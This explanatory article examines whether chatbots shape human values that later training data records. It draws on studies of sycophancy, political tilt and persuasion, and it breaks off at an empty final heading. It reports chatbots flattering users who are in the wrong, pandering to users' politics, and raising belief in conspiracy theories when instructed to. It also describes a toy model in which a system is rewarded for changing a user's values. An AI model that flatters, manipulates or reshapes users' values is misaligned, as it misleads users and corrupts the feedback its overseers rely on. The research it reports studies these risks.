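# Whether AI systems shape the human values that later training data records, and how to model the loop

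## What is the feedback loop between chatbots and human values?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and hundreds of millions of people use them for work, study and private decisions. The feedback loop between chatbots and human values is a proposed cycle in which models learn values from people, influence the people who use them, and then learn again from those people's writing and ratings.

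1. A model expresses some values, meaning that its answers favour them over others.
2. People who talk with the model shift towards those values.
3. The shift enters the record, in what people write or in how they rate a model's answers.
4. A later model learns from that record and expresses the shifted values in its turn.

Nothing in the argument depends on whether a model holds values in any deeper sense. It also needs no plan on anyone's part.

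*AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), an AI ethicist's essay in Nautilus, describes the loop for a popular audience, with ideas from chatbot conversations passing into social media feeds, news stories and academic papers, which become training data for the next generation of models. The essay doesn't measure any of these steps, and draws on transcripts that worried users emailed to the writer, who admits that a reader might attribute the pattern to confirmation bias.

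### How a model learns from people

Training starts with a corpus, a body of text from which the model learns to predict language. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts those probabilities towards what the corpus contains. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives the idealised result of one round of retraining as

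$$P_{t+1}(\cdot \mid c) = Q_t(\cdot \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the text so far, *Q* is how often each possible token follows it in the new training data, and *P* is what the retrained model predicts. The model copies these frequencies, so if 70% of passages about frail parents go on to recommend care at home, about 70% of the model's continuations will too. If people start writing differently about family duty, the next model's predictions will change to match.

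Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, raise the probability of answers people preferred to the alternatives, or score the model's own attempts and reinforce the ones that score well. Human judgements about which answers are better are called preference data.

These methods can exaggerate the opinions in their training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, and trained three open models on them using five sequences of methods. On questions that the training had covered in other wording, all five sequences left the models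 more one-sided than their data. On questions outside the training, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers returned close to the proportions in the data. The training examples were multiple-choice answers that spelled out an opinion, a much stronger signal about values than a company gets from ordinary ratings of recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that different algorithms also produced different values from identical preference data.

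### Values, beliefs and opinions

A value is a lasting view about what is good, right or important, for example that children owe care to their parents. A factual belief is about how things are, such as what a care home costs. An opinion is a position on one issue, such as whether the state should pay relatives who give up work to provide care.

Opinions usually draw on both values and factual beliefs, so evidence about one of the three does not carry over to the others. A man who learns that such payments would cost far more than he supposed may turn against them without changing his view of duty to parents. An experiment that recorded his change of opinion would reveal nothing about his values. Much of the evidence cited for AI influence has this limitation because it concerns opinions or factual beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026)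 cites one experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted views on policy, and another in which short AI dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories by a fifth.

Fewer studies measure values directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as goals that hold across situations and that people rank against one another. Their 200 American participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend anything, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who chatted moved towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than the readers did (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard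 deviations). By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, that difference was close to zero. Those who chatted also spent almost four minutes longer on the task than the readers, so the extra time, and not only the conversation, could have contributed to the difference.

In this experiment, people changed how much weight they gave their values during one task. The loop argument concerns how people rank their values over years, which changes more slowly, and the experiment found no lasting change in that ranking.

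### The mind route and the text route

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to look after her father, who can no longer live alone. The answer is polite and seems balanced, but most of it is about protecting her job and her health. Some weeks later, she writes about the experience on a forum for carers.

On the mind route, the conversation has led her to think that her own life deserves more weight relative to her duty to her father. She says so on the forum in her own words, without using a chatbot. If a developer later collects the forum's posts as training data, the data will include a human view that a model helped form.

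On the text route, she was tired, so she asked the chatbot to draft the post, changed two sentences and published it. The same corpus now contains a paragraph in favour of putting oneself first, but nobody's values have changed. Model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on other models' output, arises through the text route.

A developer might be unable to tell the two posts apart, but the difference matters because only the mind route supports a claim about human values, at least until other people read the drafted post and are influenced by it. Both routes can also shape a single piece of writing. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the advice that participants wrote straight after chatting shared more words and meaning with their own conversation than with other participants' conversations with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. They wrote it while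 their priorities leaned towards personal goals. That leaning was gone by the next task, but the advice would have preserved it if they had posted it online.

Ratings are also an imperfect record of people's values. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes users who select, rate, edit and repost a model's outputs, which developers then reuse for training. Exposure to those outputs also changes what the users find desirable. People may also rate differently when they know what the rating is for. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Participants who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, at their own expense,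 because they wanted to teach it fairness.

A record can also shift without either route, because different people are now producing it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes changing a user's interests from changing who the users are. For example, a media outlet that becomes inflammatory may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away without persuading anyone. Something similar may be happening among chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If a company's customers changed in this way, its preference data would shift even if no individual customer's values did.

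### Why one weak link is enough to weaken the loop

If each link passes on a fraction of what it receives, the strength of the loop is the product of those fractions, which is zero if any link passes on nothing. In an invented example, a chatbot leans one unit further towards self-reliance than the people it serves. They take up 5 per cent of that lean, 90 per cent of their shift reaches the record, and the next model learns 90 per cent of the recorded shift. About 4 per cent of the original lean comes back (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9). A second round adds less than 0.2 per cent, and after any number of rounds the total settles about 4 per cent above where it began. Even if the next model amplified the shift, learning 150 per cent of what it received, less than 7 per cent of the original lean would come back.

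Chatbots can still influence or harm people when the loop is broken. If chatbots change people's values a great deal but later models never learn from those people, the influence is strong but runs in only one direction.

Companies can deliberately weaken a link in the loop. Törnberg and colleagues trained paired copies of a small model on simulated feedback, one copy from a mostly Democratic audience and the other from a mostly Republican one. The copies chose different answers to 31.9 per cent of new questions. When both copies instead received feedback drawn from the whole population, the figure fell to 3.8 per cent. They ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the shared feedback clearly made the copies disagree less.

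*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* offers some reassurance about the text route, reporting that a fairly small amount of high-quality real data stabilises repeated training even when synthetic text is abundant. That remedy depends on the real data coming from outside the loop. If earlier models had already changed the minds of the people who wrote it, the real data would also contain the models' influence, through the mind route.

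### Where the argument came from

The idea predates chatbots and comes from research on recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, songs or products a person sees. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and repeatedly retrained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. The users' behaviour grew more alike, but they got no more benefit from what they consumed. Because the simulation held their underlying preferences constant, the loop changed the record of their behaviour without changing what they wanted.

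In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let users' wants change as well. In their model, each click or failure to click shifts the user's interest in the item. Under mild conditions, interest in anything shown repeatedly becomes extreme, and this happens even with random recommendations, though slowly. But the outcome depends on what the modeller assumes about users' psychology. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) proves that no loop arises if certain kinds of random noise affect users' interests. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) remarked that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real platforms have on users' preferences.

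Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, explicitly described the loop for language models: models learn beliefs from human data, reinforce them through what they generate, absorb the reinforced beliefs and feed them back to users. They see a large difference from recommenders, which tailor their choices to each user. Developers mostly train a language model on the preferences of all its users together, so any narrowing would happen across the whole population at once. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, simulations and chat logs, and call the evidence preliminary. Others have since described similar loops, though not always about values. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), for example, links usage, generation and retraining, but its variables are human cognition, data quality and model capability.

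### Why it matters for alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want, so it needs some measure of what people want. Qiu and colleagues object that developers treat preference data as a source of truth that the model has not influenced. If the loop is strong, that data partly reflects the model's own influence. A model could earn the same ratings by teaching users to want what it offers as by learning what they already wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that alignment that only satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish respecting people's agency from winning their compliance by shaping their desires.

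A system can even be rewarded for changing people's values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first time a system shows them to him, it scores −100 by his original values. He then becomes a believer, and each later showing scores +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises its total score, with each step judged by Bob's values at the time, does best by converting him. This is a toy example with numbers chosen to make the point, and the loop can operate without such an incentive. But the example shows why a rising approval score is poor evidence that a system serves the values people started with.

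Tomašev and colleagues worry about a different kind of feedback. An assistant that adapts slowly to its user may act on what that person used to value, and so pull them back towards their earlier values.

### What a test of each link would have to show

| Link | What a study would have to show | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A model expresses a value | Its answers lean the same way across many topics, wordings and languages, compared with the people it serves | A lean on one questionnaire |
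| People shift | Users rank their values differently from comparable non-users, months later | A changed opinion, or a shift measured minutes after a chat |
| The shift enters the record | The same people's unaided writing or ratings carry the shift | Chatbot vocabulary in public text, or a change in who is writing |
| A later model learns it | A model trained on that material expresses the value more than an otherwise identical model trained without it | Training on deliberately lopsided answers |

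To prove the loop exists, researchers would have to follow a single value through all four steps and compare the result with what would have happened if people had never used the first model. Demonstrating each step with a different value in a different population would not be enough. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to gather causal evidence because they can randomly assign users to conditions and observe them for long periods.

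## Do chatbots push people towards one view or back towards their own?

A chatbot can influence people's views in two ways. If its answers have a tilt, meaning they consistently lean towards some values more than its users do, it pulls all its users in the same direction. If it is sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering whoever is using it, it makes each user more confident in the view they already hold.

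Suppose a brother and sister disagree about giving up work to care for their father. On a scale from 0 (your own life comes first) to 10 (duty to a parent comes first), he is at 2 and she is at 8. Both consult a chatbot whose answers are at 3, and each moves a tenth of the way towards it. He ends at 2.1 and she at 7.5, so they are closer together and their average has fallen from 5 to 4.8. A sycophantic chatbot would tell each that they were right. If that increased each one's distance from the midpoint by a tenth, he would end at 1.7 and she at 8.3. Their average would still be 5, but they would find it harder to agree.

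Chatbots that push everyone towards the same view make a population's views more alike, while sycophantic chatbots preserve or widen the differences. Sycophancy may also make people surer of their positions without changing those positions, so that family, friends and new evidence have less effect on them later.

### Which way models lean

USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a review by Yalda Daryani and colleagues at the University of Southern California, who drew on recent studies in psychology, computer science and linguistics. They conclude that models often reflect "WHELM" perspectives, meaning Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness and give less weight to tradition, authority and community, which are more central in many non-Western cultures. The review is an opinion piece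 about other people's measurements, and it compares models with the world's cultures in general. A model's views could be typical of its users in California but far from those of its users in Kerala.

Political questionnaires give more exact numbers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 topics, including gun control, abortion and a universal basic income. Grok 4 took the conservative side on 41.3 per cent of them, GPT-5 on 21.6 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, on 17.6 per cent. All three leaned progressive, but no human sample answered the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models are more progressive than the public. For example, a model that supports requiring the measles vaccine in schools has no tilt relative to the public on that topic if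 most people support it too.

If Republicans and Democrats favour different chatbots, as Törnberg and colleagues' evidence suggests, the gap in tilt between Grok 4 and GPT-5 could make people within each party more alike while moving the parties apart.

### How much depends on the wording

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested whether a model keeps its position when a second prompt assumes the opposite one. The researchers built about 115,000 pairs of prompts from the controversy sections of Wikipedia articles. One pair asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and then why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Another model rated how far the two answers agreed, from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the researchers converted the average into a score from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3, Claude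 Opus 4.1 66.1 and GPT-4o 24.6. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5, which means that it usually argued for whichever side the prompt named.

Refusals complicate the comparison because a model that declines both prompts is scored as fully consistent. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8 but refused 30 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost as high and refused less than 7 per cent of the time, although it often answered that it lacked the information to judge. The prompts are also unusually leading. Asking a model to explain why it believes something comes close to telling it to argue a case, and a model that argues whichever side the prompt requests may still favour one side when asked an open question.

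These results qualify any claim that a model has one fixed set of values. GPT-5 leaned progressive when Geng and colleagues asked it to choose between two statements, but its chat version would argue for either side when Gupta and colleagues told it what it believed. Fortune (2025) reports similar sensitivity to steering in an MIT study of 16 million answers about an election. Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that developers could have models start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it. That would reduce sycophancy, but everyone would get the same opening answer, with any tilt it has.

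### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side

Earlier research on sycophancy mostly measured agreement with factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approve of what their users do. On everyday requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more. The paper's labels suggest that this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. The models also approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

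Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled one of their real conflicts and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's behaviour or to disapprove of it, and the endorsing version approved about as often as commercial systems do.

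| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the difference, on a seven-point scale, between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Labelling a reply as human or AI didn't significantly change its influence, even though people trusted replies labelled as human more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received endorsement.

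Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments compared only endorsement with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more self-righteous and how much came from criticism making them less so. They also measured people's judgement of a single quarrel straight after the advice, which doesn't show whether their values changed in a lasting way.

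Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward sycophancy even when it makes people worse at resolving their conflicts.

Longer exposure to sycophantic chatbots may make dealing with other people in general feel harder and less rewarding. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, draws this conclusion from five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a sample that matched the US census. This effect is closer to a change in values than a judgment about one argument is, though three weeks is still short.

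### Sycophancy about politics

A preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included the control group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Its three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, some with one instructed to challenge them, and some with one that had no special instructions.

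*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, and the ordinary chatbot, which ran on a GPT-4 model, did not significantly increase extremity. People who talk politics with a chatbot that hasn't been told to flatter them may therefore be affected less than the sycophantic chatbot's results suggest.

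In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. A chatbot that supplied facts supporting the user's side led to more extreme attitudes than one that supplied facts against it. When neither chatbot supplied facts, there was no such difference. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided choice of facts accounted for the change in attitudes. A chatbot tilted towards one view could also influence people through its choice of facts, but it would favour that view whoever was asking.

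Users are much more likely to see a chatbot as biased when it disagrees with them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. And people discount a source that they think is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. The conversation changed their minds less when they believed the model was politically biased. A chatbot that leans against a user's politics may therefore meet some resistance, while one that agrees with the user rarely does.

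*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model in which an AI adviser tries both to be accurate and to make the user feel better off, so its advice leans towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users recognise this sycophancy and can correct for the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Naive users take the biased advice at face value, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs.

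### A model's position can change during a conversation

The lean that researchers measure in a model's first answer may not last. Geng and colleagues recorded models' initial answers, then tested what happened when the models debated, were exposed to persuasion, read long texts or did research on the web.

The debates used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety questions, chosen because models from different companies disagreed on them. Each model picked a supporting or an opposing statement, discussed the question with another model for ten rounds, and then picked again. GPT-5 switched statements in 54.7 per cent of cases. This doesn't mean that it abandoned over half its values, because the figure only counts switches on questions where another model was ready to argue the opposite case. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from the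 side it had started on. Claude Sonnet 4 switched in 24.9 per cent of cases and moved an average of 19.1 points.

Grok 4 chose a side on each of the 51 political topics, read up to 80,000 words by or about a conservative or progressive figure, and chose again. It switched 27.2 per cent of its answers, but the net shift was smaller because some switches went in opposite directions. Its share of conservative answers fell by about 15 percentage points after progressive texts and rose by about 2 after conservative ones. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice without any reading in between. When the models researched the same subjects on the web, where they mostly gathered short excerpts, only 10.8 per cent of Grok 4's answers and 1.7 per cent of GPT-5's switched.

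All these changes happened in the context, the text a model reads when it answers, and did not alter the underlying model. A new conversation would start from the original position unless a memory feature carried the old material over. The debating partners were models instructed to persuade, and few people argue with a chatbot so persistently. Still, a chatbot that starts with the same leaning for everyone could end a long conversation much closer to the user's view.

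Personal information about the user may have a similar effect on a model, though not always on its opinions. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* and found that personal information made them more emotionally accommodating. Whether it also made their judgements less independent depended on the role they were playing.

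### Which push is stronger in ordinary use

Simulated conversations suggest that chatbots are sycophantic. For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American voter, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the simulated user's starting view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, according to the abstract of the paper, which has not been peer reviewed. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. However, the researchers told the simulated voters to persuade the chatbot, which most real users don't try to do.

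Bisbee and colleagues therefore also analysed 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They listed 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and ChatGPT's words in each conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations where the user asked for a particular political perspective. For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32, and the figure barely changed when they compared conversations on the same topic.

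The same analysis roughly compares the two pushes. When a user's wording was balanced, ChatGPT's predicted score was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its vocabulary therefore followed the user's and had almost no constant lean of its own. But adopting someone's words is a weak form of agreement, and an argument can be one-sided even when its vocabulary is balanced. The conversations also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and the users had sought out a free, unrestricted interface.

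No study has yet measured how far chatbots push the same people towards one view and how far back towards their own in everyday use. Evidence suggests that sycophancy is stronger when users reveal what they think or describe something they have done, especially in a personal conflict. When someone with no view of their own asks an open question, the chatbot has little to agree with, and any slant in its answer can influence them more. The choice of chatbot also matters, since the Claude models were much more consistent than the GPT models in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

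The two pushes can also work in the same direction. A chatbot that sides with each user in their quarrels gives people different verdicts, but it encourages all of them to give more weight to their own point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. If people kept giving their own view more weight, sycophancy could leave them as divided on politics as before while making them more alike in how readily they put themselves first.

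## How far can a chatbot that sets out to persuade move people, and for how long?

Researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds about election candidates, government policies, conspiracy theories and moral offences. These experiments show how much a chatbot can change people's views when instructed to persuade them, but they provide little evidence about ordinary use, where an assistant usually has no instruction to promote a view. Most of them measured opinions or factual beliefs rather than values.

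### Candidates and policies

Lin and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, roughly 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and wrote down their reasons, which the researchers gave to the chatbot. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved people by about 10 points.

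The 3.9-point shift is a change in support on a 100-point scale, not the share of voters who changed sides. Someone whose support for Harris rose from 5 to 9 would almost certainly still vote for Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that the chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising existing supporters. The effects reached double digits on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Views of Trump and Harris may have been harder to move because Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

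Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with UK adults and collected 76,977 responses for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science. In each conversation, one of 19 models defended an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

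### What made the models persuasive

A model's size mattered less than how it was trained. Across all the models, those trained with ten times more computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive on average. Two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by about twice that much. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change someone's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Using information about the individual user added less than half a point on average.

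Appeals to people's values were less persuasive than facts. One of the eight strategies was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, for instance by telling a traditionalist that paying family carers honours the duty to parents. Models using it were less persuasive than models with no particular strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results suggest that the chatbots changed opinions mostly by changing people's beliefs about the facts rather than their values.

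A smaller experiment kept the facts constant and varied only the values in the framing. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a neutral chatbot or with one that argued for a higher or lower budget. The two framed chatbots moved people's spending preferences in opposite directions. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, in some cases by hardening their original position. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and another 178 recruits didn't finish it or had conversations too short to count. Still, the results suggest that framing works by appealing to values people already have, and can fail when it conflicts with them.

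It is less certain whether conversation itself makes a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

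### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with people skilled at persuasion. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking with a human or a machine. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes.

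The models moved people about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional fundraising canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours using a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they didn't improve significantly.

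The models' advantage came largely from how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation.

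The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked with Claude gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Donating part of a study bonus is a small sacrifice, though a larger one than ticking a box.

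### Persuading people of false beliefs

If people are persuaded mainly by facts, true positions might have an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference in size that wasn't statistically significant. The standard version produced similar results. However, arguments against the theories produced more very large shifts, and 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour.

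Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points but left the fall almost unchanged, at 11.0 points. Some of the remaining rise came from true statements arranged to mislead. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief substantially when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer's choices can therefore determine which way a model moves people, even when someone else writes the instructions.

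In the last experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

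This matters for the third link in the feedback loop, where people's changed views enter the record. A chatbot could change people's private beliefs more than their public writing. The reluctance may not extend to rating a model's answers, since nobody else sees the ratings. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers considered it unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories.

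### Can a chatbot change moral judgements?

The smallest of these experiments comes closest to measuring values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each one, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same wrong again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight wrongs once more.

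The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for severity when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise came from only 26 people and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The main measure, a persuasion index, divides each shift by the first rating. It averaged 0.087 immediately after persuasive conversations and −0.020 after neutral ones. Two weeks later, the averages were 0.158 and 0.030.

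The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which makes its effect hard to separate from regression to the mean. People's ratings fluctuate, so a more moderate rating tends to follow an unusually extreme one even if nothing has happened in between. The index counts any such drift as success after a persuasive conversation, but after a neutral one it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose one person drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4, both by chance. They would score +0.125 and +0.33 after persuasive conversations, but −0.125 and +0.33 after neutral ones, which partly cancel out. Chance alone could therefore produce a higher index in the persuasive condition.

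Teng and colleagues address this in a supplementary analysis that splits the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Straight after the conversations, neither set of controls had changed significantly, and the persuaded ratings had shifted significantly more than the matching controls (p = 0.045 towards leniency and p = 0.008 towards severity). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, but the control conversations were about pets and similar subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the wrong itself for five minutes. Thinking it over might soften a harsh judgement without any persuasion. Adding a group in which the chatbot pushed people towards the extremes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

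The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, control ratings that began above 5 had also fallen significantly, although nobody had argued with those participants about them. The persuaded ratings held steady over the same period, which Teng and colleagues treat as a sign that persuasion lasted. But they don't report whether persuaded ratings changed more than the matching controls between the first rating and the follow-up, which is the comparison needed to show a lasting effect.

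Ratings after two weeks didn't differ significantly from the immediate ones (p = 0.691 for leniency and p > 0.999 for severity), although the abstract also describes the effect as growing stronger over that period. Some standardised effect sizes did increase, but the gap between the persuasion and control indexes hardly changed, from 0.107 to 0.128.

A lasting shift in these ratings would not necessarily mean that values had changed, since someone may judge the manager less harshly and still care just as much about fairness. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less consistently, and after two weeks the persuasive and neutral conditions no longer differed overall.

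### How much of the effect lasts

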